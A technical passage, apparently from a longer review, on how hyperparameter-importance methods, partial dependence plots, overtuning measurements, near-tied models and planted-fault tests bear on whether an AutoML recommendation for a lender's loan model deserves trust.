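A setting's importance also depends on which values the user allowed. Suppose the lender's search had included a third learning rate, so high that the model got only half of the loans right at either depth. The learning rate's importance would rise from 89% to more than 99%, although the recommended configuration, its score and its advantage over the default would be the same. A setting can have high importance because some of its values do a lot of harm, even if the choice among sensible values makes little difference. Fawcett and Hoos similarly object that averages over a whole space need not apply to any particular good configuration.

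One remedy is to focus on the best trials. A method called PED-ANOVA compares how often each value of a setting occurs among, say, the top tenth of trials and among all trials. It sums q(p/q − 1)² over the values, where p is a value's share of the top trials and q is its share of all trials. If half of all trials used a low learning rate but nine-tenths of the top trials did, the learning rate would score 0.64. If deep and shallow trees each made up half of both groups, tree depth would score zero.

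This fails when the system also chooses the learning algorithm, as most AutoML systems do, because many settings then exist only for some choices. A linear model has no tree depth. In *Conditional PED-ANOVA*, Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe (2026) show that the usual workarounds can fail badly. In their test problem, a switch determines whether the result equals x, which ranges from −5 to −2, or y, which ranges from 2 to 5, and lower is better. Every result in the better half therefore comes from x, and y does not exist in those trials. Yet PED-ANOVA rated x and y almost equally important for reaching the best results when they used the common workaround of discarding trials in which a setting was absent. It also failed to identify the importance of the switch, which largely decides whether a result is in the better half. Filling in a default value for the absent setting didn't help.

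The correction by Baba and colleagues credits a setting only for differences among trials in which it exists, and attributes differences between branches to the switch. They tested it on a benchmark with six learning algorithms. The most important factors included the choice of algorithm and the settings of the two algorithms that reached the highest accuracies, 0.926 and 0.853. This result is plausible, but nobody knows the true importances in a real problem, so they also tested the correction on artificial problems.

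They point out that Optuna, a widely used program for hyperparameter search, leaves conditional settings out of its importance ranking by default. If the lender's system had chosen between linear models and trees, the ranking would omit tree depth. A loan officer who saw it might conclude that depth made no difference.

### What a setting did and what tuning it could do

HyperSHAP helps sort out these disagreements because it puts several kinds of explanation into the same form. Each is a game-theoretic "game", a rule that assigns a value v(S) to every group of settings S. Shapley values divide the total among the settings. In the formulas below, λ⁰ is the default configuration, λ* is the recommended one, and λ ⊕ λ⁰ takes the settings in S from λ and all others from the default. VAL is the validation score.

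| Game | Value of a group S | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | VAL(λ* ⊕ λ⁰) | the score after switching S to the recommended values |
| Sensitivity | variance of VAL(λ ⊕ λ⁰) over random λ | how much the score varies when S varies |
| Tunability | maximum of VAL(λ ⊕ λ⁰) over all λ | the best score that tuning S alone can reach |

Functional ANOVA corresponds to the sensitivity game. A fourth game compares a search program's results with the best known results. Wever and colleagues tried it on deliberately flawed optimizers.

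A small example shows how sensitivity and tunability differ. A model has two settings. The first can be 0 or 1, and the second can be any whole number from 0 to m. The model scores one point if the first setting is 1 and another if the second is m, so the best score is 2. Both settings start at 0. Since each is worth one point, one would expect them to be equally important.

Under tunability, the two settings are equally important, and each gets 1. Under sensitivity, the first gets 1/4 and the second gets m/(m + 1)². If m is 9, that is 0.25 against 0.09, so the first setting looks almost three times as important. This is because a random draw finds the right value half the time for the first setting but only one time in ten for the second, so the second setting rarely changes the score and the variance is small. Someone who used sensitivity to decide what to tune would neglect the second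 setting, even though tuning it improves the score just as much and they are less likely to get it right by luck.

If both settings instead start at their best values, both tunability scores fall to zero because there is nothing left to gain, while the sensitivity scores stay at 0.25 and 0.09. The second setting therefore scores 1, 0.09 or 0, depending on the game and the baseline, and all three scores are correct.

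Sensitivity can fall as settings are added. Suppose a model scores 1 only if two on-off settings are both off, which is also the default. Varying one of them at random gives a variance of 1/4, but varying both gives only 3/16, because the model then scores 1 just a quarter of the time, so the two settings have a lower sensitivity together than either has alone. Tunability can't fall this way, because someone tuning an extra setting can always leave it at its default.

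The contrast between ablation and tunability matters more to the lender's claim that the learning rate made the difference. Wever and colleagues examined a search that tuned a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Ablation attributed most of the improvement to the initial learning rate. Under tunability, the learning rate was as important as momentum, which controls how far each training step continues in the direction of earlier ones. The two had a negative interaction, meaning that they were partly substitutes. The search had changed the learning rate, but tuning the momentum could have brought a similar gain.

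The same could be true of the loan model. Suppose a tree depth other than the recommended one would have scored 0.84 with the default learning rate. Then tuning either setting alone can reach 0.84, and tuning both reaches 0.86 if that is the best possible score. The tunability values are 0.03 each, with an interaction of −0.02. The ablation values are still 0.045 and 0.015, because they are calculated with the depth the system recommended. Most of the gain came from the learning rate, but that doesn't mean the lender needed to change it.

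Tunability seems to be a better guide than functional ANOVA to which settings to tune. Wever and colleagues used each method to pick a neural network's two most important settings, then ran new searches over only those two. The searches based on tunability generally reached high accuracy sooner. The two methods picked different pairs on all nine datasets the paper lists, and on two of them the pairs had no setting in common. This is good evidence about which explanation helps a person search, but not about whether the final model is good enough to use.

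### Plots of a model of the search

An importance score doesn't say which values are good. A partial dependence plot does, by showing how the average error changes as one setting changes. With c(λ) for the error of a configuration, as before, the height of the curve at the value λ_S of the chosen setting is

c_S(λ_S) = E[c(λ_S, λ_C)],

where λ_C stands for all the other settings and the average gives every combination of them equal weight. For the lender's four configurations, the average error is 0.195 at the default learning rate and 0.150 at the new one, so the curve falls. With more settings, a program draws n random combinations of the others and averages the errors that the surrogate model predicts for them.

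*Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots* (Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) shows that these curves can be wrong after Bayesian optimization. The search saves time by concentrating on promising configurations, so the surrogate has little data about the rest of the space. The better the search avoids bad configurations, the less data it provides about them. Suppose 90 of the lender's 100 trials used a low learning rate and 10 used a high one. If low and high rates each took up half of the allowed range, a plot for tree depth would still give them equal weight, and half of the curve would depend on predictions based on only ten trials.

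They tested this with a neural network on 35 datasets, giving the optimizer 200 trials on each. On one dataset, the plot for the maximum number of units in a layer sloped upwards, which suggested that larger networks made more errors, but the true curve sloped downwards. A data scientist who relied on the plot would have made the networks smaller.

Their first remedy is to show how uncertain the curve is. A Bayesian surrogate already attaches a variance to each prediction. At each point on the curve, they average the variances of the n predictions there,

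ŝ²(λ_S) ≈ (1/n) Σ ŝ²(λ_S, λ_C⁽ⁱ⁾),

and draw a band of about two standard deviations on either side. For the misleading plot the band was wide, which at least warned against reading much into the slope.

Their second remedy is to split the space. Each of the n combinations of other settings has its own curve, and the plot averages them. The program searches for a cut, such as a learning rate above or below some value, that separates curves with similar patterns of uncertainty from the others. It repeats this within each part and draws a separate plot for the part that contains the best configuration. After six splits, the bands in that part were 30% to 52% narrower on average, depending on the setting, and 50% to 62% narrower at the best value. For all seven settings, the curves also matched the true ones better on average. On an artificial function, however, splitting sometimes made the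 match worse when the search had been very selective.

Narrower bands help only if the surrogate's uncertainty estimates are accurate. Moosbauer and colleagues acknowledge that the plots show what the system has learned about the settings, and that how well this matches the settings' real effects depends on the quality of the surrogate. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about engineering, where a surrogate that replaces a slow simulation adds its own assumptions and uncertainty.

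This also affects importance scores, because most programs compute them from a surrogate. Wever and colleagues prove that if a surrogate's predictions are off by at most ε, the Shapley values are off by at most 2ε, because a Shapley value averages differences between two predictions, and in the worst case one is too high by ε and the other too low by ε. If the lender's surrogate can be wrong by 0.02, the Shapley values can be wrong by 0.04. The learning rate, scored at 0.045, would then still have a positive true value, but the depth, scored at 0.015, might have a negative one.

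An explanation can also change as the search goes on. When Wever and colleagues explained the surrogate of a 6,000-trial search at several stages, the number of layers in the network appeared important after 60 trials. The batch size, the number of examples the network processes in each training step, became important only by trial 1,500. Tunability also requires an estimate of the best score that each group of settings can reach. Wever and colleagues estimated this by drawing random configurations, and the explanations kept changing until they had drawn about 10,000. The lender's search had 100 trials, so a chart based on its surrogate could look quite different after another hundred.

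### Recommendations based on past datasets

When a system recommends what worked on similar datasets, it may not have run any trials on the lender's own data. An explanation then has to start from the dataset descriptors instead of trial results.

*Explaining AutoClustering* distinguishes two designs. One finds the past datasets whose descriptors are closest to the new dataset's and proposes the pipelines that did best on them. The other trains a model on past results to predict each pipeline's score from the descriptors. Users can explain such a prediction in the same way as a loan decision, using descriptors of the dataset instead of facts about the borrower.

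The paper illustrates this with a system that has to group records of shoppers' movements through a store. The system computes descriptors of the data, including how strongly the points cluster (0.92, which is high) and how well simple round clusters fit (−0.08, which is poor). It recommends DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions of any shape. Shapley values then divide the credit for this choice among the descriptors: +0.24 for the tendency to cluster, +0.17 for the spread of the data, +0.15 for the poor fit of round clusters, +0.12 for kurtosis and −0.06 for the small number of columns.

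The first three make sense, but kurtosis doesn't, because it measures how common extreme values are in a column, while DBSCAN depends on how close the points are to one another. A rule about kurtosis is also among the five most influential rules in an analysis of the recommender as a whole. The paper treats kurtosis's contribution to this choice as minor, but 0.12 is half of the largest contribution and not far below the third largest. The system may have learned a pattern that arose by chance in its training datasets. An expert who saw this explanation would have some reason to doubt the recommendation, although DBSCAN is a sensible choice for data like these.

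Unlike explanations that credit a learning rate, explanations of this kind therefore give the user a claim to check, namely that the new dataset resembles the old ones in ways that matter. The lender could ask whether the similar tables also came from lending or merely had the same number of rows and columns. According to the paper, systems that search for similar datasets often do poorly on data unlike anything they have seen, so this is worth checking.

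Past results can also help decide which settings to tune. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) presents MetaSHAP, which uses more than nine million earlier pipelines to rank settings by importance and suggest ranges for them. As with HyperSHAP, the explanation proved useful by improving the search. Bayesian optimization reached higher accuracy, and reached it faster, with this advice than without it.

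A recommender also learns from scores on past datasets, and for clustering even these scores are doubtful. There are usually no correct groups to compare with, so many systems use indices that measure how compact and well separated the groups are. *Explaining AutoClustering* warns that such indices favour algorithms that aim for the same kind of compactness. A recommender trained on them could learn to prefer those algorithms, and even a perfectly faithful explanation would report only which descriptors led to that preference.

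### What a higher validation score leaves open

All these methods explain differences in validation score, often using a surrogate model's estimates of that score. They don't show whether the score reliably predicts how well a model will perform on future loans.

If the default and the recommended model both turn out to be right about 82% of next year's loans, the lender has gained nothing by switching. The Shapley values would still be 0.045 and 0.015, because they have to add up to the recorded gain of 0.06, whether that gain was real or came from noise in the validation scores or from the leaked column of reminder letters. Functional ANOVA and partial dependence plots would not reveal either problem, since they use the same scores.

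In both cases the explanation is faithful but doesn't count in favour of the model. A narrower confidence band or a more accurate surrogate doesn't change that, because it brings the explanation closer to the validation scores without making those scores a better guide to results on future loans.

The formulas would work equally well with a better measure. The lender could train the four models in the table, test them on loans from a later year, and divide the difference in accuracy or money lost among the settings. The shares would then explain a difference that the lender cares about. But the lender's reason to rely on the recommended model would be the results on the later loans, which would be just as good a reason without the shares.

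## Recorded searches: how often the recommended configuration is really better

The lender would have to wait for later loans to find out whether the recommended configuration is really better than the default. Researchers who compare search methods can often find out at once, because they record a test score for each configuration as well as a validation score. The search never uses the test scores, so anyone can check afterwards whether the configuration with the best validation score was also a good choice for new data. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) made this check for seven published collections of searches.

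### Overtuning

At any point in a search, one configuration leads because it has the best validation score so far. Whenever a new leader takes over, the validation score improves, but the test error may get worse. Let e(first) be the test error of the first leader, e(last) that of the final leader, which the system recommends, and e(best) the lowest test error of any leader along the way. Schneider and colleagues define

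overtuning = e(last) − e(best)

relative overtuning = [e(last) − e(best)] / [e(first) − e(best)].

Suppose the test error starts at 0.20, falls to a low of 0.15 and ends at 0.17. The overtuning is 0.02 and the relative overtuning is 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4, so the search lost 40% of the possible gain. A relative overtuning of 1 means the recommended configuration is no better than the first one, and a higher value means it is worse.

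Validation scores can be much too optimistic without any overtuning. If the first leader has a validation error of 0.30 and a test error of 0.40, and the second has 0.20 and 0.35, both validation errors are too low, but the search still chose the better one. A search can also be useful despite overtuning. In the earlier example, 0.17 is worse than 0.15 but still better than 0.20.

### What the records show

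The seven collections are very different. One contains 62,208 neural-network configurations for each of four datasets, while another covers 176 datasets with about 29 configurations per search. In about 38.5% of all runs, no leader ever improved on the first one's test performance by as much as 0.001, on a scale that for measures such as accuracy runs from 0 to 1. Relative overtuning is unstable when the possible gain is that small, so the paper sets these runs aside when it measures severity. Of the rest, about 60% showed no overtuning and about 10% ended no better, or worse, than they began. Out of 1,000 runs, this comes to roughly:

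| Result on test data | Runs |
|---|---|
| Never improved by 0.001 or more | 385 |
| Improved and kept the whole gain | 370 |
| Lost less than a tenth of the gain | 60 |
| Lost between a tenth and all of the gain | 125 |
| Ended no better than at the start, or worse | 60 |

In about 445 of the 1,000 runs, the recommended configuration was not noticeably better than the first one tried. That share, 44.5%, is much higher than the 10% in the paper's abstract, which applies only to runs with a gain to lose. But many of the 385 runs may have had little to gain, because the first configuration was already good or the settings made little difference.

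The starting point matters too, because several collections used a random configuration instead of the software's default, and the default is probably harder to beat. The test scores are also estimates. Because e(best) is the lowest of several noisy scores, it will tend to be too low, so some of the measured overtuning is probably noise.

Overtuning varied widely between the collections that make up these totals. The collection with four datasets showed almost none. In two others, more than half of the runs that the paper kept showed overtuning, and more than 15% lost all of the gain or more.

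### When overtuning is more likely

Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 runs from one of the collections to find out what makes overtuning more likely. Each run tried 500 random configurations and had a separate test set of 5,000 cases. The runs covered every combination of four learning algorithms, three performance measures, three dataset sizes and four ways of splitting the data, each repeated ten times on each of ten datasets.

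The odds of overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 cases for training and validation as with 500. Compared with a single split into training and validation data, five-fold cross-validation cut the odds by about a quarter, and repeating it five times with different splits cut them by almost 40%. More data and better validation also made overtuning milder when it occurred.

The learning algorithm made the most difference to the odds of overtuning. They were about five times as high for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as for the elastic net, a simple linear method. If the elastic net overtuned in 20% of cases, CatBoost would overtune in about 56%. XGBoost, which is also tree-based, and a neural network fell in between. Longer searches also raised the odds, though the effect levelled off.

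The search method mattered less. A separate analysis compared random search with two Bayesian optimizers, HEBO and SMAC3, over 250 trials, using a single performance measure. The Bayesian optimizers overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by about a quarter less when they did. HEBO also chose configurations that came closer to the best it had tried, while SMAC3 showed no clear advantage here.

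These are exploratory results from only ten datasets, all with two possible outcomes. Schneider and colleagues point out that with so many runs, even negligible effects are statistically significant. Still, several of the risk factors apply to the lender, which has only 1,000 records, uses a single split and scores by accuracy. When overtuning occurred, it removed a larger share of the gain for accuracy than for the other measures.

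### How much of the lender's gain could be luck

The recommended configuration got 172 of 200 validation loans right, or 86%, compared with 80% for the default. How high would the best score be if tuning had achieved nothing? Suppose that all 100 configurations are truly 80% accurate and that their errors are independent. Each score then varies around 80% with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028.

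The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

0.80 + 2.5 × 0.028 = 0.87.

The observed 86% is slightly lower than that. A single model with a true accuracy of 80% has only a 1.8% chance of getting 172 or more loans right. With 100 such models, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.982¹⁰⁰, or about 84%, so the whole gain could be luck.

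In practice the errors are not independent, because all the models predict the same 200 loans. If those loans happen to be easy, every score goes up, which doesn't help one configuration beat another. If the scores have correlation ρ, the expected boost from picking the highest score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.8, the expected best score is about 83%, and luck alone is a much less likely explanation for a six-point lead. If the system saved each model's predictions, the lender can check how often the models make the same mistakes.

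Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured this effect in ORCETRA, their own AutoML program. They first estimated it with σ√(2 ln K), a common approximation for the boost from picking the best of K independent scores, each with standard deviation σ. The formula predicted that choosing a model by its test score would inflate that score by 1.30 percentage points. The actual inflation, compared with the test score of the model that validation data would have chosen, averaged 0.27 points. It was zero on two thirds of the datasets and 3.25 points on the worst one. Part of the gap between the predicted and actual inflation arises because the formula compares the winner with an average model rather than a well-chosen one, but much of it arises because the models were scored on the same test cases.

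They suggest using the formula as a rough screen, because a lead smaller than its result can't be trusted. For the lender the result is 0.028 × √(2 ln 100), or 8.6 points, which is more than the six-point lead. The lender also has far fewer cases than Zhang and Zhao's test sets for this kind of task, which had a median of 6,000.

Shapley values would divide the gain between the learning rate and the tree depth in the same way whether it was real or luck.

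### Evidence that supports the recommendation

The most direct evidence is a test on data not used in the search. Suppose the lender waits for the outcomes of 500 more loans and scores both models on them. The recommended model gets 420 right (84%) and the default gets 405 right (81%). They disagree on 45 loans, of which the recommended model gets 30 right and the default 15. The recommended model leads by 15 loans, with a standard error of about √45, or 6.7 loans. This is a lead of 3 percentage points with a standard error of 1.3. The lender has a good reason to prefer the recommended model, though the gain is probably smaller than the six points in the validation results.

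Without the default's score, the 84% would show how good the model is but not whether tuning had improved it. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, warn that a poor tuning procedure can even produce a worse model than the default settings would. They also point out that people often tune without realizing it. If the lender's data scientist tried three ways of filling in missing incomes and kept the one that scored best, the search was larger than the 100 recorded trials suggest.

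A test set stops being a fair test once people use it to choose. If the lender is disappointed with the 84% and tries the runner-up on the same 500 loans, the better of the two scores will again tend to be too high. ORCETRA's results had the same bias because the system automatically scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best result. It appeared to beat two established AutoML systems on 57% of 513 datasets. Zhang and Zhao then reran 143 of them with a separate validation set, an enforced time limit and equal computing power for each system. ORCETRA's share of wins on these fell from 59% to 34%, and its lead over each rival was no longer statistically significant. Choosing on the test data accounted for about 5 percentage points of the drop, and unequal computing time for most of the rest.

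With only 1,000 records, the lender may not want to give up any for a test set, and can use nested cross-validation instead. The lender divides the records into five parts of 200, sets one part aside and runs the entire search on the other 800, using cross-validation within those 800 to choose a winner. It scores the winner on the 200 held-out records, repeats this for each of the other four parts, and averages the five scores. If the inner cross-validation also uses five parts, choosing the winners takes 5 × 100 × 5 = 2,500 training runs, compared with 500 for a single search with ordinary cross-validation.

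The five searches may choose five different configurations, so nested cross-validation estimates how well the selection procedure works, not how well the lender's final model will perform (*BRIDGE*, 2026). It also can't correct for problems in the data, such as unrepresentative samples and incorrect labels (*Model validation in machine learning*, 2026).

Ordinary cross-validation inside the search makes the winning score more reliable, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a much better model. Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, tuned models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and harmful skin lesions in photographs. The models were scored by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With one type of network, five-fold cross-validation reduced the gap between the winner's validation and test scores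 by 0.116 in searches on 100 X-rays, but by only 0.012 in searches on 3,000, compared with a single fixed split. The final models generally did about equally well on test data whichever method had chosen them, although cross-validation took about five times as much computing.

The 14,400 runs show a similar pattern. Compared with a single split, repeated cross-validation reduced the gap between validation and test performance by 0.028 on average, but it brought the chosen configuration only 0.007 closer to the best one in the search. So for someone deciding whether to rely on a recommendation, the main benefit of cross-validation is a validation score closer to test performance.

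### When several models do equally well

Luck matters most when the leading candidates are close. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of how to estimate the effect of the best option in a randomized experiment, finds that the estimate is most biased when samples are small and options are nearly tied. Using separate data to choose the winner and to estimate its effect nearly removes the bias, though it leaves less data for each step. When one option is clearly ahead, a correction is usually unnecessary.

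Suppose the lender's runner-up got 171 validation loans right, one fewer than the winner. The two models disagree on 25 loans, and the winner gets 13 of these right and the runner-up 12. A difference of one loan is little reason to prefer the winner, yet one applicant in eight would get a different decision if the lender used the runner-up instead.

Such models may also have different explanations. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, give the example of two equally accurate lending models, one of which rejects people mainly because of income and the other because of credit history. They ran two AutoML systems, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets and collected all the models that scored within a set margin of the best. For each input, they calculated the share of these models in which it was among the most important inputs. They then subtracted the highest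 share from 1. A result of 0.6 means that no input was among the most important in more than 40% of the models.

With a small margin, AutoGluon's result was close to zero on most datasets, so its near-equal models largely agreed on which inputs mattered. H2O's models agreed much less, both on the inputs and on individual cases. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers limited H2O to 20 models and measured importance differently for some of them. Still, it suggests that nearly tied models don't always have conflicting explanations.

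Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) found more disagreement in *CASHomon Sets* when they compared different types of model. They searched on nine datasets, two of them about credit, and kept every configuration whose error was within 5% of the lowest. On every dataset, different types of model relied on the inputs to different degrees, though the differences were larger on some datasets than on others. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) compared how inputs affected predictions in the best model with the average across models that performed almost as well. The two closely matched on a dataset about energy efficiency, but not on one about forest fires. The paper recommends showing users this average and how much the models vary around it.

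If the lender sees an explanation of only the winning model, it may conclude that income is what predicts default, when an equally good model relies on credit history. An explanation can be perfectly faithful to the winning model and still give no reason to choose that model over the runner-up.

Looking at explanations of all the near-equal models carries a different risk, because people can pick the model whose explanation they like. Woźnica and colleagues call this x-hacking. The imagined physician who chose the second-best heart-disease model because it relied less on the patient's sex did something similar, though with good intentions. The choice lost little accuracy if the two models scored almost the same, but it gave the physician a model that seemed to confirm a mistaken belief.

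When models nearly tie, the lender could still choose the one whose errors cost less, or one that doesn't use postcodes, provided that it settles on the criterion before it knows which model that would select. It could also have a loan officer review the applications on which the models disagree.

### Loans unlike those in the records

In these benchmarks, the test data generally come from the same dataset as the training data, often through a random split. The results therefore show how often chance misleads a search when new cases resemble old ones. Sauer and colleagues call this kind of check internal validation. A model that passes it can still fail external validation, which uses data from another time or setting.

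A recession could change which borrowers fail to repay. The recommended model, with its deeper trees, might drop from 84% to 74% because it learned details of the old loans that no longer hold, while the default model might drop only from 81% to 76%. The search would have picked the worse model for the new conditions, even if it hadn't overtuned on the old data. The seven collections can't show how often this happens.

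Testing on 500 later loans would give the lender some protection, because those loans would reflect any changes in the economy up to that point. But like the original records, they would leave out the applicants the lender turned away.

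## Tests with planted faults: what explanations help to find

A test on later loans can show the lender that a model fails, but not why. An explanation might reveal the cause, and sooner. Researchers can't easily tell from ordinary models whether explanations do this, because nobody knows for certain what is wrong with those models. They therefore put a known fault into a search, a dataset or a model, check that it has taken effect, and see whether the explanation reveals it. In some experiments they also show the explanation to people who don't know about the fault and ask them whether they would use the model.

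### Faults in the search

HyperSHAP, the program that divides the credit for a score among the hyperparameters, can also test a search program for weaknesses. For each group of hyperparameters, it takes the score that the search program reaches by tuning only that group and subtracts the best score that any of several search programs reaches by tuning the same group. A perfect search program would get zero for every group.

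Wever and colleagues tried this on two deliberately flawed optimizers. One tuned each setting separately and ignored interactions between settings. Its losses on single settings were small, but the explanation showed both positive and negative interactions, a sign that it tuned settings well individually but badly in combination. The other optimizer could not tune weight decay, which keeps a neural network's weights small and was the most important setting for that dataset. The explanation showed a clear loss for weight decay and for its interactions with other settings.

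The lender's two settings show where these patterns come from. Suppose that neither a lower learning rate nor deeper trees help alone, but that together they raise the validation score from 0.80 to 0.86. A program that tests one change at a time finds no gain and keeps the defaults. It loses nothing when only one setting can be tuned and 0.06 when both can, so the whole loss is an interaction. Suppose instead that tuning the learning rate alone can raise the score to 0.84, tuning the depth alone to 0.81 and tuning both to 0.86, but that the program cannot change the learning rate. It loses 0.04 when only the learning rate can be tuned, nothing when only the depth can, and 0.05 when both can. The explanation would then assign −0.04 to the learning rate and the remaining −0.01 to the interaction.

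The method found both faults, but the faults were crude, and Wever and colleagues knew what they had planted. The method also needs better searches to compare with, and the lender has only its one search of 100 trials. If every program in the comparison shares a weakness, the difference is zero and the weakness stays hidden.

Segel and colleagues designed some of DeepCAVE's displays to reveal a search's faults without comparing it to a better search. One display draws each configuration as a point on a map, with similar configurations close together. If all the tried configurations are in one corner, the search may be stuck on one that beats its neighbours but not others farther away.

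Another display is for searches that save time with small trial runs. The lender's system might first train every configuration on 100 loans, then train only the most promising ones on all 800. This works if the small runs rank configurations in roughly the same order as the full runs. If deep trees did badly with 100 loans but very well with 800, the search would throw out its best candidates early. DeepCAVE shows how closely the scores from small and full runs agree, and a low correlation is a warning. But the correlation only includes configurations with both scores, so if the search never gave the deep trees a full run, the display can't show that dropping them was a mistake.

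These uses are plausible, but the 2025 paper on DeepCAVE reports no test of them. It mentions that people have used the program to analyse searches with up to 39 hyperparameters, but it reports no experiment in which users tried to find a fault.

### Early tests on images

Researchers have tested explanations of models much more thoroughly, mostly with image classifiers. A feature attribution for an image is a heat map that highlights the pixels given the most credit for the classifier's output.

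In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then sorted pictures of empty skies and empty forests with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. The heat maps also highlighted the backgrounds, so they revealed this fault.

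The heat maps were much less useful for other faults. When the researchers swapped the labels of a tenth of the training pictures, the heat maps for the mislabelled pictures looked much like those from a network trained on the same pictures with the right labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. The researchers also replaced a trained network's upper layers with random numbers, which ruins its predictions. Several methods, including one called Guided Backpropagation, still produced nearly the same heat maps, so those heat maps can't be a faithful account of how the network reaches its answers.

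In the same study, 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells a classifier of dog breeds. They saw pictures, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. They firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but mostly cited its wrong predictions as the reason. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds. Most noticed that the heat map highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet the median ratings were 2 or 3, depending on the heat-map method, and some people still recommended the model. People therefore rejected a model more firmly for faults they could have caught without an explanation than for the one they needed an explanation to find.

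The researchers had also known where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the user doesn't know. They trained networks to estimate children's ages from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital's tag to every X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They trained other networks on images with a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the signal to a new image switched its prediction to the group paired with that signal more than 85% of the time, and as sound only if this happened less than 10% of the time.

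When the tag was in the X-ray, the heat maps of the faulty networks highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal explanation, which highlights only the tag, ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. But the heat maps of sound networks, which ignored the tag, also tended to highlight it, with similarities from 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore only modest evidence that a network relies on it. For X-rays without the tag, the heat maps gave no clear sign of the fault, and no method reliably revealed the blur.

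This study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. Without an explanation, the median rating of a faulty model was 4, meaning that people would probably recommend it. Three kinds of explanation each lowered the median to 3 among people who didn't know that there might be a spurious signal. The explanations helped, but they left people undecided about a model they should have rejected. Among people who had been warned, only TCAV lowered the median to 2. TCAV measures how strongly a network responds to a concept that the user names, so it works only for people who already have a suspicion to test.

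### What newer tests add

More recent methods locate planted signals well, including some that the older heat maps could not have shown. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to recordings of emotional speech so that a classifier came to rely on them. The explanations marked the moments of a recording that mattered most and located the coughs with an average score of 0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The paper concludes that such explanations would expose the fault to a developer who didn't know about it. That is plausible for a cough, because anyone who plays the recording can tell that it is not a sign of happiness. But a classifier trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some weight, perhaps because coughs were rare in its training data, so false alarms remain a problem.

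*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) deals with a planted fault that does not appear in the image being explained. The fault was a small patch added to some of the training images for a classifier that had to recognize sheep. The classifier then misclassified a test image without the patch. An ordinary heat map could not reveal the patch because it highlights only parts of the test image. The paper's method traces a prediction back to the training images that influenced it most and highlights the important parts of those images, which revealed the patch. When more of the training images contained the patch, accuracy on sheep fell and the method gave the patch more weight.

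This removes one of the limits that Adebayo and colleagues found in 2022. Somebody must still look at the highlighted patch or listen to the cough and recognize that it is irrelevant to the task. These results measure how well the methods locate a signal, not whether an uninformed person would recognize it as irrelevant.

### When attributions disagree

A user who applies two attribution methods to the same prediction may get different answers. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists and compared the leading methods. They found that the methods often disagree and that practitioners have no principled way to resolve the disagreements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites results for six methods on four benchmarks, with a median correlation between the methods' rankings below 0.5, where 1 would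 mean the same order.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods answer different questions. Suppose an applicant earns $80,000, and the lender's model gives a score that depends only on income. A gradient measures how the score reacts to a slightly higher income. A Shapley value measures how much this applicant's income adds compared with some baseline, say an applicant who earns $40,000. Three quite different models could produce the same Shapley value:

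| How the score depends on income | Score at $40,000 | Score at $80,000 | Shapley value of income | Effect of a small raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 40 | 60 | +20 | higher score |
| Rises until $60,000, then stays level | 40 | 60 | +20 | none |
| Rises until $70,000, then falls | 40 | 60 | +20 | lower score |

In the model that levels off, the gradient is zero and the Shapley value is 20, and both are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends checking that two methods explain the same output and use the same baseline before interpreting a disagreement between them. If one method gives different rankings on repeated runs with identical settings, it is unstable.

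The table also shows that an applicant can't tell from a Shapley value of +20 whether a raise would help. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem affects every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the baseline. It is linear if each input to a model that only adds up separate effects gets the attribution it would get alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients, another popular method, meet both conditions.

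For any such method, they show that one can choose any attribution for an input and any behaviour of the model near the case in question, and construct a model that has both. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't rule out any behaviour. Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from an attribution whether the model responds to small changes in an input. Let sensitivity be the rule's chance of spotting a response and specificity its chance of correctly finding none, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

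specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A rule that always detects at least 80% of responses will also raise a false alarm at least 80% of the time for some model that doesn't respond, so the user could do as well by guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around the case, and the baseline must include values outside that neighbourhood. Second, the range of possible models must be rich enough to include models that behave one way near the case and very differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Linear models do not, and for them the common methods give the right answer. Tree-based models such as the lender's predict in steps instead of along slopes, so the theorem as stated doesn't strictly cover them, though one could build a table like the one above out of steps.

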